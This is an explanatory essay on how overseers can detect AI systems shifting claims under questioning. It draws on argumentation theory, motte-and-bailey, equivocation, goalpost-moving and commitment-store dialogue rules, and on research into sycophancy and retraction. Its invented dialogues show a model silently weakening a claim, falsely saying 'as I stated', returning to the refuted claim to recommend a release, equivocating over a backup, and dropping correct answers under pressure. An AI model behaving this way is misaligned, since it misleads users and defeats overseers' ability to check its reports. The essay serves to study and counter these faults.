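# Detecting when AI systems shift their claims under questioning

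## What counts as shifting a claim

Many people who ask AI assistants for code reviews, medical explanations or research summaries question an answer before relying on it. The reply sometimes differs from the original answer. Often the change is a correction that helps the user. But the claim may also have become weaker or vaguer with no mention of the change, which a user can easily miss without comparing the two answers side by side.

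In an invented example, an engineer shows a model a proposed change to a server program that has a memory leak, meaning that it keeps taking memory without releasing it until the machine runs short. The model says that the change "eliminates the memory leak" and that a six-hour test under heavy load will confirm it. The engineer runs the test, and memory use still climbs by 40 megabytes an hour. The engineer shows the model the result, and it replies, "As I stated, the change reduces the leak under normal load." Two turns later, the engineer asks whether the new version can go out, and the model recommends release "because the leak is fixed".

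Here, a claim is a statement the system presents as true, including its scope, qualifiers and stated confidence. "Eliminates the leak" and "reduces the leak under normal load" are therefore different claims. The heavy-load test refutes the first but has no bearing on the second. The recommendation to release depends on the first, because a server that leaks more slowly still eventually runs out of memory.

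### Variations on the dialogue

As it stands, the exchange is a motte-and-bailey retreat. The speaker defends an easy claim when challenged, then returns to the harder one once the challenge ends. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the move in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, after a medieval castle whose defenders withdraw to a tower when attacked and later reoccupy the land around it.

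Suppose the model had instead ended by advising a limited release "because the change reduces the leak under normal load". It would not have returned to the strong claim, but it would still have made a silent revision, in which a speaker replaces an earlier claim with a different one without saying so. The engineer would get better advice than in the original exchange, but anyone who kept only the first answer would still have the claim that the change eliminates the leak.

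Equivocation means using one expression in two senses so that an argument appears to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives a stock example: the end of life is death, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" switches from meaning stopping to meaning purpose. The memory-leak dialogue would have the same fault if its opening line were "the change fixes the leak". Under challenge, "fixes" would mean "reduces under normal load", but in the release recommendation, "fixed" would have to mean "gone". This variant is harder to catch than the original because a word-for-word comparison of the first and last answers would find nothing wrong.

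The remaining variants all come from the middle line, the reply to the test. The model itself had proposed the six-hour test. If it then answers that "only a month of live traffic could show whether the leak persists", it is moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for evidence after the evidence has met it.

If the AI system answers that "memory figures depend on the allocator and the traffic mix", the reply is true but gives the engineer nothing to check. This is evasion, which means answering without committing to anything testable. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, a system for generating test conversations, describe the same fault as hedging or drifting around the central claim and giving peripheral details instead of the figures or terms a reader would need to verify it.

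In an open retraction, the speaker states that an earlier claim no longer stands: "I said the change eliminates the leak. Your test shows that it doesn't, and I withdraw that claim." The speaker doesn't have to offer a replacement. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, count a model as retracting when it acknowledges that its answer was wrong, whether or not it then gives a correct one, though they study only acknowledgements that come immediately and without a challenge. The fairly strict grading rubric in *Features as Rewards* (2026) requires a retraction to state exactly which part of the claim the model is withdrawing, so "let me retract the above claim" fails. The rubric also allows a retraction to count as substantive when the original claim was correct, so it grades clarity and leaves accuracy to a separate check.

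If only the middle line changes, the last one stays in place, and the model would withdraw the claim and then rely on it again two turns later. This is a realistic failure. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an assistant that polishes a memo for a board meeting and then learns that the memo is for an engineering postmortem. The assistant accepts the correction and adds root causes, but the prose still reads like a board presentation. The paper also tested two older models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and scored their final answers for traces of an interpretation the user had ruled out. Coding tasks scored 0.256 and writing tasks 0.125. The paper's explanation is that an early assumption about code becomes part of its interfaces and data structures, where a local edit won't remove it. A model's acknowledgement of a correction is therefore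 weak evidence that the content has changed.

### Separating a shift from an honest revision

Whether an AI system has shifted a claim depends mostly on whether the content changed, whether the system announced the change, and whether new evidence or argument justified it. In an honest revision, all three are true.

A claim shifts when its meaning changes, and the amount of rewording is a poor guide to that. "Removes the leak entirely" would restate "eliminates", while a single added qualifier can make a different claim. Tang and colleagues count it as self-contradiction when a later turn contradicts an earlier correct claim by shifting a qualifier or reframing it. Context can also supply scope that the sentence lacks. If the engineer had asked only about normal load, "under normal load" would be a clarification and the overseer would have less reason to object, although "reduces" would still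 be weaker than "eliminates". But the model had tied its claim to a heavy-load test, so the qualifier can't be excused as a clarification.

In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) proposes a framework for judging whether an AI system stays the same interlocutor over time. Under this framework, a system that revises its position should say so and give its reasons, along with any new evidence. Natangelo calls an unacknowledged change of stance "semantic drift". Saying "As I stated" goes further than drift, because it tells the engineer that no change took place. Announcing a new view is also different from correcting the old statement. *Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (2026), which models how people correct their public accusations, treats the two as separate events, because someone can express a new view while others can still read the old accusation. Similarly, if a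 colleague has copied "eliminates the memory leak" into the release notes, the claim can remain there after the system announces a new view.

Justification is the hardest of the three to judge. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of answer change. In unsupported-yielding, a model gives up a correct answer under pressure that carries no new information. In their example, a model correctly identifies Brendan Canty as a musician, then switches to "poet" when asked only "are you sure?" In rational-updating, a model corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence, as when it attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky and changes to Max Bruch after reading a reference note.

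These definitions suit experiments, where the researcher knows the correct answers. They don't cover cases where a model corrects a wrong answer after only being asked "are you sure?", or abandons a right answer because of credible but misleading evidence. To cover both, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a revision by the support available when the model made it, whether or not the new answer is correct. By that criterion, the correction is unjustified, but abandoning the right answer may be reasonable. The criterion is also easier for overseers to use, since they usually don't know the correct answer.

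Unjustified changes often move toward the user's view. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence, and how often it happens varies greatly between models. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts agreement as sycophantic when it replaces independent judgement or prevents appropriate correction; politeness, warmth and genuine agreement don't qualify on their own. A sycophantic change can be fully open. For example, a model that answers a bare "are you sure?" with "Sorry, you're right, the change doesn't work" openly changes its claim without a reason to. Not every change is sycophantic, however. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) criticizes evaluations that treat the first answer as the model's assessment and attribute any later change to sycophancy.

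Applied line by line to the dialogue and its variants, the questions come out as follows.

| Line | Content changed? | Announced? | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As I stated, the change reduces the leak under normal load" | Yes: weaker verb, narrower scope | No, and "as I stated" denies it | In part: the test rules out "eliminates" but doesn't support the new claim |
| "The leak is fixed", as the reason for release | Yes: back to the strong claim | No | No |
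| The same line, after an opening that used "fixes" | Yes, in sense though not in wording | No | No |
| "Only a month of live traffic could show…" | The claim stays; the standard changes | No | Only if the model explains why six hours was too short |
| "Memory figures depend on the allocator…" | Unclear | No | Nothing to assess |
| "I withdraw that claim", after the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Sorry, you're right", after "are you sure?" | Yes | Yes | No |

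Evasion fits the definition of a shifted claim least well, because it leaves the overseer with no second claim to compare with the first. The overseer should ask again in a form that permits only a checkable answer. Moving the goalposts also fits poorly, because standards of proof sometimes should rise, for instance when someone discovers that a test was faulty. The overseer then has to assess the reason given for the new standard.

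### Shifts without intent to deceive

These definitions don't require a plan to mislead. A language model generates each reply from the text it is given. As Natangelo points out, nothing persists inside the model between calls; the application resends the conversation each time, and may leave out the early turns of a long one. The model's earlier claim is either one piece of text among many or missing altogether. A reply can therefore fit the latest message well and contradict the first answer without anything resembling a decision to contradict it.

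Shapira and colleagues gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions along with a user's mistaken belief. They told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in the other that only an independent grader would. The false belief shifted answers towards the error by a similar amount in both conditions, even though a separate check confirmed that the models understood who the audience was. So the models weren't simply feigning agreement for their audience. Training on human approval could still have left them with a habit of agreeing regardless of who reads the answer.

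Yang and Jia studied the related question of why a model doesn't retract an error that it can recognise when asked separately. Either the model treats the wrong answer as true while writing, or it detects the error but doesn't report it. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to estimate which answers the model was treating as correct. Models tended to retract answers they internally marked as wrong and keep those they marked as right, which favours the first explanation. The main experiments used small models from 2024, so they show how such failures can arise but provide little evidence about what a much more capable system might do on purpose.

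An overseer who had to establish a motive before reporting a shift would need this kind of access to the model's internals, and would still be arguing about what the readings meant. It is easier to work from the public record, which contains the original claim, the later one, anything the model said about the difference, and whatever evidence arrived in between. Argumentation theory has a suitable concept, the *commitment*, which is a claim that a speaker remains publicly answerable for until openly withdrawing it, whatever the speaker believes. The running list of these claims is the speaker's commitment store. An overseer can show that a shift took place without knowing the motive, though motive still matters for deciding what to do about a model that keeps shifting.

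A *judge*, which can be a person or a model, often reads the transcript to decide whether it contains a fault or, when two AI systems argue against each other, which one won. Judges need the whole conversation because a contradiction between turns cannot appear in a single answer. Tang and colleagues test model judges on pairs of conversations, one of which contains a fault in exactly one turn. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation and correctly identifies the faulty turn and the type of fault. A judge that only picks the better conversation may have done so for the wrong reason.

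### Why the answer has to stay fixed

An overseer may have no way to directly check the whole of a long proof or an audit of thousands of records. Researchers in scalable oversight study how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system in such cases. One approach is adversarial questioning, in which the questioner tries to find flaws in the answer by probing individual steps and looking for inconsistencies. Each question is small enough to check, and many such checks together build confidence in the whole answer.

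*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organiser checking a model's claim that its schedule contains no conflicts. The organiser lists all *J* requirements the schedule must satisfy and repeatedly draws one at random to check against the records. If there is a conflict, each draw exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model answers. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, 100 independent draws would still miss it about 61 percent of the time, so the organiser needs many passed checks, all on the same schedule.

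Now suppose the model is allowed to change the schedule as it answers. The organiser asks whether a speaker, Lee, can attend both a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel that starts at 10:15. The model moves the panel to 10:30, and the check passes. But another session may already have booked the panel's room for 10:30, and the organiser checked that room ten questions ago, before the move. Because each check was passed by a slightly different version of the schedule, the total number of passes is very little evidence about the version the organiser is about to publish.

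Zhang and colleagues therefore hold the statement and its records fixed for the length of a review. The model may revise them, but doing so starts a new review and resets the evidence to its starting value, so support for an earlier version doesn't carry over. A schedule is easy to hold fixed because it lists specific times and rooms. A sentence like "The change eliminates the leak" is harder, because the model can keep the wording and change what "eliminates" covers. An overseer who relies on such a sentence has to specify its meaning as well as its wording.

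## How motte-and-bailey retreats and equivocation work

A speaker can change what a sentence claims while keeping its wording, or openly change the claim and deny it. Shackel described both tactics in a 2005 paper attacking postmodernist philosophy. He named five rhetorical manoeuvres, and the three most relevant to shifting claims are Troll's Truisms, Motte and Bailey Doctrines and Equivocating Fulcra.

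### Shackel's account

The retreat is named after a type of castle in which the motte is a tower and the bailey is the land around it, enclosed by a ditch. Nobody wants to live in the tower, which is dark and damp. The ditch can stop a few attackers but not a large force, so the tower exists only to make the land easier to keep.

In Shackel's analogy, the bailey is a position that its proponent wants but can defend only against light criticism, and the motte is one that the proponent can defend but doesn't much want. The more a claim implies, the more useful it usually is to its proponent, and the more critics can attack. In the memory-leak dialogue, "eliminates the leak" would justify a release, but "reduces the leak under normal load" would not.

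A Troll's Truism is a mildly ambiguous statement that can be read as a trivial truth or an exciting falsehood, so the truth can make the falsehood seem credible. One of Shackel's examples is the title of Berger and Luckmann's 1967 book, *The Social Construction of Reality*. Early in the book, they explain that they mean the construction of beliefs. Shackel treats such truisms as the simplest kind of motte-and-bailey doctrine. But a doctrine can also be a body of beliefs with a dull, defensible core and bolder claims around it, in which case no single sentence has to be ambiguous.

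An equivocating fulcrum is a word with a double meaning that many arguments can depend on. Once one author has established such a word, others can use it in their own arguments. Michel Foucault, for example, wrote that "truth" should be understood as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel tests this by replacing the word with its definition throughout a passage, which turns striking claims about the politics of truth into mundane remarks about institutions. In another passage, he numbers fourteen expressions and judges that eight carry the redefined sense, three the ordinary sense, and three both.

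Many readers took the motte-and-bailey doctrine to be a fallacy or a form of equivocation, but its inventor rejected both descriptions in a later clarification. The doctrine is not a fallacy because it is a set of propositions rather than a bad argument. It does make fallacies easy to commit, especially offering arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey. Nor does it require equivocation, since a speaker can retreat from a bold proposition to a modest one by using different words, without any word changing its meaning. An overseer who searches only for ambiguous words will therefore miss many retreats, including the one from "eliminates" to "reduces".

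The blogger Scott Alexander helped to popularise the term, and his *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) includes a step that Shackel's castle metaphor lacks, in which the speaker claims to have meant something obvious all along. For example, some people say a "singularity" is certain because the word only means a time when technology has become too different to imagine, but everywhere else they use it for a specific scenario of runaway machine intelligence. The claim to have meant the obvious thing all along is a false report about the conversation, and it is the easiest part of the retreat to check against a record.

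### The form of the argument

Researchers who had human experts debate physics problems, including one about a melting iceberg, repeatedly encountered an equivocating argument that they reduced to a simple form. A speaker asserts X and says that X implies Y. But X has two readings: X1, which is true but doesn't imply Y, and X2, which implies Y but is false. Each step holds on one reading, but neither reading makes both steps hold.

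Suppose a model has been copying files off an old server and reports, "The backup is complete, so you can wipe the old disk."

| Reading of "the backup is complete" | Is it true? | Does it follow that wiping the disk loses nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| X1: the backup job ran to the end | Yes | No |
| X2: the backup contains every file | No: the job skipped files that were open at the time | Yes |

The administrator notices that the mail database is missing and objects that the backup isn't complete. The model replies that the log shows the job finishing without errors, which is true. If she had instead accepted that the backup was complete and asked why that makes the disk safe to wipe, the model could have replied that a complete backup holds everything on the disk, which is true in the other sense of "complete". The argument is bad, but the model can answer an objection to either step because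 it chooses the meaning of "complete" after she objects.

She could attack both steps together by pointing out that if "complete" means the job finished, files may be missing, and if it means every file is there, the claim is false because the mail database is missing. Shackel uses this approach against Foucault. If Foucault is only redefining "truth", his claims are mundane. If he is offering a theory of truth, then under that theory a statement is true exactly when society's procedures produce it. Under any acceptable theory of truth, "the sun revolves around the earth" is also true exactly when the sun revolves around the earth. Society's procedures once produced that belief, so Foucault's theory implies that the sun did revolve around the earth. This refutation rules out both readings, but it takes several pages for one word. An argument with five ambiguous terms, each with two readings,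 has 32 combinations to rule out.

Asking the model which reading it means takes much less work. If it says that the job ran to the end, the administrator disputes the inference. If it says that every file is there, she points to the mail database. But this only works if the answer is binding, meaning that the model can't rely on the other reading without first withdrawing what it said. Otherwise, the model can say that the job ran to the end and, when she objects that a finished job may skip files, reply that a complete backup naturally includes them. She has then used up a question without settling the meaning. With binding answers, five questions settle the five ambiguous terms.

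An overseer also has to ask what a claim means before anyone objects to it. In *Manipulative underspecification* (2025), the philosopher Justin D'Ambrosio describes a manoeuvre called pied piping, in which a speaker leaves a range of interpretations open and later commits to one of them retroactively, depending on how the audience responds. The speaker can plausibly claim or deny any of the interpretations. In such cases, there may never have been a definite first claim to compare with the later one.

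Writing the claim down makes some of these shifts easier to catch. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* suggests that the motte-and-bailey move would be harder if people had to set their arguments out visually, since the move depends on changing the central claim over time without others noticing. A written record would show the change from "eliminates" to "reduces", but it would help with "the backup is complete" only if it also recorded which reading the speaker had accepted.

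### Weakening the claim or changing the test

In *Here be Dragons*, Boudry (2011) studies how pseudosciences survive criticism. One chapter, which draws on a paper written with Johan Braeckman, describes deflationary revision, in which a theory looks specific and exciting at first, but its advocates water it down once it runs into trouble. Jehovah's Witnesses predicted that Christ would return in 1873–74, and afterwards claimed that he had returned as an invisible spirit. Sigmund Freud traced all neuroses to repressed sexual desire, or libido. When soldiers' neuroses after the First World War fitted this theory badly, he kept it universal by stretching "libido" to cover a general kind of self-love.

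Boudry rightly identifies the retreat to the motte with deflationary revision, but a motte-and-bailey retreat also needs a return to the bailey. A religious group that settles permanently on the invisible version of a prophecy has only deflated its claim. The philosopher André Kukla, whom Boudry quotes, calls the return a "switcheroo", in which someone argues for a weak version of a hypothesis and then carries on as if they had established a strong one. Alternating between the switcheroo and its reverse can keep an indefensible position going indefinitely.

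Weakening a claim is often the right response to evidence, and scientists do it all the time. Boudry objects to ad hoc repairs because they explain away a particular anomaly without any theoretical progress or unification. An overseer can similarly check whether a narrower claim adds anything new that a test could refute. "Reduces the leak under normal load" passes, since anyone can measure it. The fault in that reply was the phrase "as I stated", which presented the narrower claim as the original one.

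Another of Boudry's chapters gives an example that combines a deflationary revision with an X1/X2 argument. The biochemist Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design, called a biological system irreducibly complex if removing any one part makes it stop functioning, and argued that such systems are a powerful challenge to evolution. On a weak reading, the system loses only its present function. Such systems exist, and evolution can produce them. On a strong reading, no part or simpler precursor could have done anything useful in any other setting. That would be a serious problem for evolution, but Behe never showed that any system meets this condition.

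The philosopher Robert Pennock objected that a simpler version of a system might serve some other function. Behe replied that Pennock had substituted his own concept. The biologist Kenneth Miller pointed to the small bones of the mammalian ear, which evolved from parts of the reptilian jaw and worked well there. Behe replied that Miller, too, had made up a definition. Then Behe's ally William Dembski tried to repair the concept by tying it to the system's basic, original function, which in effect committed him to one reading. According to Boudry, this made the definition clear but left the argument without force, because evolution can produce systems of that kind without difficulty.

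Goalpost-moving works differently, because the claim stays the same and the test changes. Behe's claim that these systems could not have evolved by natural selection barely changed. His book gave readers the impression that a plausible evolutionary pathway would be enough to answer it, but when critics offered some, he and his allies asked for the actual history instead. At a 2005 trial over teaching intelligent design in Dover, Pennsylvania, he said he would want an account of every mutation, along with population sizes and the selective value of each change. Boudry calls the demand absurd because no other science meets it and Behe asks for nothing comparable from the design hypothesis.

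For example, a pharmacist might ask a model whether two drugs interact. The model says they don't, but that two independent trials reporting an interaction would change its answer. The pharmacist finds two such trials. The model repeats that the drugs don't interact and says only a trial with 10,000 patients could show otherwise. An overseer who compares only the model's first and last claims will see no difference, so the overseer also needs a record of what evidence the model said would change its answer.

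The new standard might still be a good one. If the model had pointed out that both trials drew on the same patients, it would have been applying its original standard, which required independent trials. A reader can check a new standard by imagining the opposite result. If the model would have accepted two trials of the same size that found no interaction, the size of the trials isn't its real objection. Changing the test can also change the claim. In "There is no good evidence of an interaction", the word "good" implies a standard, so anyone who raises that standard changes what the sentence means.

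### Mistaken accusations

Shackel writes that diagnosing a doctrine as motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal", because people who know the doctrine will then see that it survived only by systematic vacillation. One critic has objected that how defensible a position is depends on who is defending it, since an expert may be able to defend a claim that a beginner has to give up. Philosophical positions also normally have a secure core surrounded by conjecture, and people can honestly be unsure where the core ends. There is nothing wrong with retreating to a safer claim and staying there, or with returning to the bold claim once there are real arguments for it. On this view, the fault lies in how someone conducts an argument, and nobody can identify it from the position alone.

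The critic has the stronger argument, and "fatal" needs a further qualification. Proof that a speaker vacillated shows that the arguments given don't support the strong claim, but the claim might still be true. This matters with language models, which sometimes abandon correct answers when pressed without evidence.

Some speakers are vague without being evasive. In a comment on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, one reader describes switching between a bold and a modest idea in private thought and noticing only a very faint feeling when it happens. The commenter worries that accusing such a person of motte and bailey makes them defensive when they should be checking whether they switched. When the original sentence was vague, a first explanation of it can't be a retreat unless something else shows what the speaker meant, though the context often does. For example, a model that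 says "the backup is complete, so you can wipe the old disk" has used "complete" to mean that every file is there, since nothing weaker would justify the advice.

Accusations of motte and bailey go wrong most often when they are aimed at groups. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes three hypothetical groups. Group A always defends a sensible claim, group B always defends a crazy one, and group C makes the crazy claim but retreats to the sensible one when challenged. A member of A who denies holding the crazy view looks exactly like a member of C who is retreating. If the accuser treats every denial as a retreat to the motte, nothing the person says or cites can count in their favour.

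*Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* adds that the pattern can appear without anyone like C. On a busy social network, some people argue for the bold version and others for the modest one, and a reader who meets both feels as if they are arguing with a single slippery opponent. *Mottes Baileys Strawmen and Cherry* (2021) grew out of an accusation of this sort, made after the writer denied that critical race theory, as a movement, holds an extreme view about deferring to minority groups. The writer asks how often one person's bailey is another's straw man. Sometimes a speaker accused of retreating only ever meant to defend the modest claim.

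Alexander noticed the same risk. He describes the motte-and-bailey as the mirror image of "weak-manning", which means attacking the worst position anyone on the other side holds. Two people who know both terms can therefore keep trading these accusations indefinitely. He suggests dropping the disputed word and arguing about the specific thing, and *Mob and Bailey* recommends talking to specific people instead of a category such as "Catholics".

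Shackel is less forgiving in a later clarification. Because a doctrine isn't a single argument, he thinks it fair to criticise its declared adherents when some of them advance the bold claims under cover of others who defend the modest ones. This seems reasonable as a criticism of the doctrine, but it can't establish that any one adherent has shifted. Commenters on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* suggest a better test of the individual, which is whether they will openly say the extreme claim is wrong. Another commenter would restrict the charge to one person who shifts within a single work, or across works that are meant to agree.

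That restriction suits AI systems well. One copy of a model may give a strong answer while another copy, in a separate conversation, gives a weak one. The overseer has then found an inconsistency that may be worth reporting, but not a retreat, because neither copy changed its claim.

### What a transcript must show

A charge of motte-and-bailey retreat requires at least three passages from the same speaker. In the first, the speaker makes a strong claim or draws a conclusion that only the strong claim would support. In the second, the speaker answers a challenge by defending a weaker claim without withdrawing the strong one. In the third, the speaker relies on the strong claim again without offering new support. Without the third passage, the transcript can show at most a silent revision. If the speaker does offer new evidence, returning to the strong claim may be legitimate.

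Equivocation is harder to prove, because the wording may never change. The accuser has to write out the possible readings of the wording and show that no single reading makes every step of the argument hold. If one does, the speaker was only unclear, and the argument should be answered on that reading. To prove goalpost-moving, the transcript must show that the speaker stated or accepted a standard beforehand, that evidence met it, and that the speaker then demanded a stricter one for no reason other than disliking the result. If nobody set a standard in advance, a demand for more evidence may be unreasonable, but it isn't goalpost-moving.

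In the backup case, suppose the administrator asks what "complete" means and the model answers that the job ran to the end. She points out that a finished job can skip open files, and the model agrees. An hour later, in the same conversation, it writes a checklist with the line "Backup complete, disk ready to wipe". This is enough to support the charge, and she doesn't have to show that the model meant to mislead her. If the line had read "Backup is missing the mail database, so copy that before wiping the disk", the model would have corrected its advice.

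## Rules of argument that bind a speaker to past claims

In the backup example, the administrator could use the model's explanation of "complete" against its later checklist only because the model was still bound by that explanation an hour after giving it. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that the rules of a conversation determine which past claims still bind a speaker. Each participant has a commitment store, and the rules specify which remarks add claims to it or remove them. Anyone who has followed the conversation can then work out which claims each speaker must answer for.

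Holding a speaker to past claims doesn't require knowing what the speaker believes. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), a review of such rules, gives the example of a defendant who maintains his innocence in court while knowing he is guilty. His innocence is one of his recorded commitments, so a prosecutor can exploit a contradiction in his account without establishing what he believes.

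The commitment store can also be used to judge whether a question is fair. "Have you stopped cheating on your tax returns?" is a standard example of a trick question, because both "yes" and "no" admit to past cheating. But Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, points out that it is a reasonable question for someone who has already admitted cheating under cross-examination. Its fairness depends on the respondent's earlier answers, regardless of what either person believes.

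Hamblin's rules also let a participant demand a resolution when the other side is committed to both a statement and its negation. The other side must then withdraw one of them. Jim Mackenzie's 1979 system, which Prakken describes, treats silence as consent, so a claim also commits the listener until the listener challenges it. That rule would work badly for AI oversight, since a user who let a long answer pass would become answerable for everything in it.

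### Kinds of dialogue and kinds of commitment

How firmly a claim should bind a speaker depends partly on the purpose of the conversation. Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), classify dialogues by their goals. People use persuasion to resolve a difference of opinion, negotiation to reach a deal, deliberation to choose a course of action, information-seeking to pass on what one party knows, inquiry to prove or disprove something, and quarrels as a verbal substitute for fighting. In an inquiry, each step builds on earlier ones, so participants try to avoid later retractions, while in a deliberation more retractions are acceptable. Most requests to an AI assistant begin as information-seeking and turn into persuasion when the user disputes the answer.

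Walton and Krabbe also distinguish two forms of persuasion dialogue. In the permissive form, participants explore what matters to each of them and can change their minds. In the rigorous form, they take one issue and work out what follows from commitments they have clearly stated, and the only retraction allowed is the one that ends the dialogue. An engineer and a model might use the permissive form to discuss whether a server update is good enough, then switch to the rigorous form to check whether "ready for release" follows from the facts they have agreed on.

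A speaker has to defend an assertion if challenged, but not a concession, which only lets the other side use the claim as a premise. If a user says that traffic is steady and the model replies "all right, let's assume so", the user can build an argument on that claim but can't demand that the model prove it.

Assertions and concessions are explicit, or "light-side", commitments. Walton and Krabbe add "dark-side" commitments, which a participant hasn't stated in the dialogue but others can infer from the participant's background, actions or remarks elsewhere. Walton's example is the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that had proposed a large expansion of national health care. Its critics argued that conservatives are committed to opposing government bureaucracy where the private sector can provide a service. Its defenders replied that conservatism could allow for compassion.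 A critic who suspects a dark-side commitment can ask, "Are you committed to this or not?"

In one of Walton's formal games, players have hidden, or "dark-side", commitments. If a player denies one, it moves at once to the explicit side, where the opponent can use it as a premise. This rule discourages false denials but gives up much of what made Hamblin's idea attractive. Prakken notes that with dark-side commitments, the legality of a move no longer depends only on public information, and that these commitments are hard to model on a computer because people are often unaware of their own. An overseer questioning a language model would do better to ask it directly and record only its answer.

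### Six moves and their effects

Prakken's review sets out a common core of moves, replies and effects. The letter *p* stands for any claim.

| Move | What the speaker does | Usual replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| *claim p* | Asserts *p* | *why p*, *claim not-p*, *concede p* | Adds *p* |
| *why p* | Challenges *p* and asks for reasons | *p since* some reasons, or *retract p* | None |
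| *p since* reasons | Supports *p* | *why* or *concede*, for each reason | Adds the reasons |
| *concede p* | Admits *p* | None | Adds *p* |
| *retract p* | Declares no commitment to *p* | None | Removes *p* if it was there |
| *question p* | Asks for the other side's view of *p* | *claim p*, *claim not-p*, *retract p* | None |

Beyond these core rules, systems differ in how they treat a *since* move. Some allow a counterargument in reply. In some, the move also commits the speaker to the conclusion, and in Walton and Krabbe's system it commits the speaker to the link between the reasons and the conclusion, "if these reasons hold, then *p*".

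In Prakken's example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga concedes the airbag but cites newspaper reports of airbags that inflate without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers said so and replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then points to the car's high top speed, and Paul retracts his claim. Under these basic rules, a retraction removes exactly one claim, so his store no longer contains "my car is safe" but still contains the statements that the car has an airbag, that newspapers reported the fault and that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters.

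A dialogue ends when no legal move remains. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, this happens as soon as the opponent concedes the main claim or its defender retracts it. The defender wins in the first case and loses in the second. A winning defender must still be committed to the original claim, so a speaker can't win by retracting a bold claim and defending a modest one. Other systems let a third party decide, as when a court convicts someone who never stops asserting his innocence.

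The core rules don't guarantee that a dialogue will end. An opponent can ask *why* about a claim, then about the reason given for it, and so on indefinitely. One remedy is to agree at the start on facts that neither side may dispute. Another, which Prakken has explored, is to let a third party reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue against the claim.

### The memory-leak dialogue, turn by turn

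Applying these rules to the memory-leak dialogue first requires translating its sentences into separate claims, which can have short labels:

- GONE: the change eliminates the leak.
- FLAT: if the leak is gone, memory use will stay flat in a six-hour test under heavy load.
- GROWTH: memory use rose by 40 megabytes an hour in that test.
- REDUCED: the change reduces the leak under normal load.
- READY: the new version can go out.

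FLAT is a reasonable reading of the model's statement that the test would confirm its claim. By showing the model the result, the engineer in effect claims GROWTH and asks *why* GONE.

| Turn | Moves | Model's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | *claim* GONE, *claim* FLAT | GONE, FLAT |
| 2. Engineer | *claim* GROWTH, *why* GONE | GONE, FLAT |
| 3. Model | *claim* REDUCED (illegal) | If allowed: GONE, FLAT, REDUCED |
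| 4. Engineer | *question* READY | No change |
| 5. Model | *claim* READY, with GONE as the reason | GONE, FLAT, REDUCED, READY |

The model makes an illegal move on turn 3. After *why* GONE, it has to support GONE or retract it, and "reduces the leak under normal load" does neither. The model could offer REDUCED as its reason for GONE, but Walton and Krabbe's rule would then also commit it to "if the change reduces the leak under normal load, it eliminates the leak", which the engineer could easily attack.

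The words "as I stated" make a separate claim about the record, and the store after turn 1 doesn't contain REDUCED. If eliminating a leak includes reducing it, then turn 3 adds nothing new. GONE also stays in the store despite the weaker claim, because only a *retract* move can remove it.

By these rules, the model never gave up the strong claim, although a reader of the transcript might blame it for returning to that claim on turn 5. Giving GONE as a reason on that turn is consistent with everything in the store. The engineer should therefore have stopped the conversation at turn 3 and repeated the question.

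Suppose she does. The rules allow the model to answer with a defence, such as "the leak is gone, since the growth comes from a cache that stops growing once it is full". The model is then committed to a statement about the cache, and a longer test would show whether memory use levels off. If it also concedes GROWTH, it must retract another claim, because GONE, FLAT and GROWTH contradict one another. To keep GONE, it would have to retract FLAT and openly give up the test it had proposed, so any moving of the goalposts would show in the store.

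The other legal answer is an open retraction.

| Turn | Moves | Model's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Model | *retract* GONE, *concede* GROWTH | FLAT, GROWTH |
| 4. Engineer | *question* REDUCED | No change |
| 5. Model | *claim* REDUCED | FLAT, GROWTH, REDUCED |
| 6. Engineer | *question* READY | No change |
| 7. Model | *claim* READY | FLAT, GROWTH, REDUCED, READY |
| 8. Engineer | *why* READY | No change |
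| 9. Model | READY *since* GONE (illegal) | No change |

An earlier system of Prakken's requires every move to leave the speaker's store consistent, so on turn 3 the model would have to retract GONE before conceding GROWTH. Under Mackenzie's looser rule, it could hold contradictory claims until the engineer demanded that it resolve them.

A pure persuasion dialogue about the leak would end with the retraction, and the engineer would win. She should keep the same store for the conversation about the release, because the model is likely to use the old claim again there. On turn 9, putting GONE back in the store would contradict FLAT and GROWTH, so the model has to find another reason for READY or retract it. It could offer REDUCED, but that claim is too weak to justify a release.

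The retraction alone wouldn't have blocked turn 9, because the six moves allow a speaker to claim again what it has retracted. GONE stays out of the model's store because the model also conceded the test result and never withdrew that concession. An overseer who has obtained a retraction should therefore also get the evidence into the store.

The store also helps detect evasion. If the model answers *why* GONE with "memory figures depend on the allocator and the traffic mix", it has neither defended the claim nor withdrawn it. In Prakken's own framework, each reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it, so anyone can work out who is winning at any point. A challenged claim counts as defeated until the challenge is answered, so a model that replies vaguely is losing.

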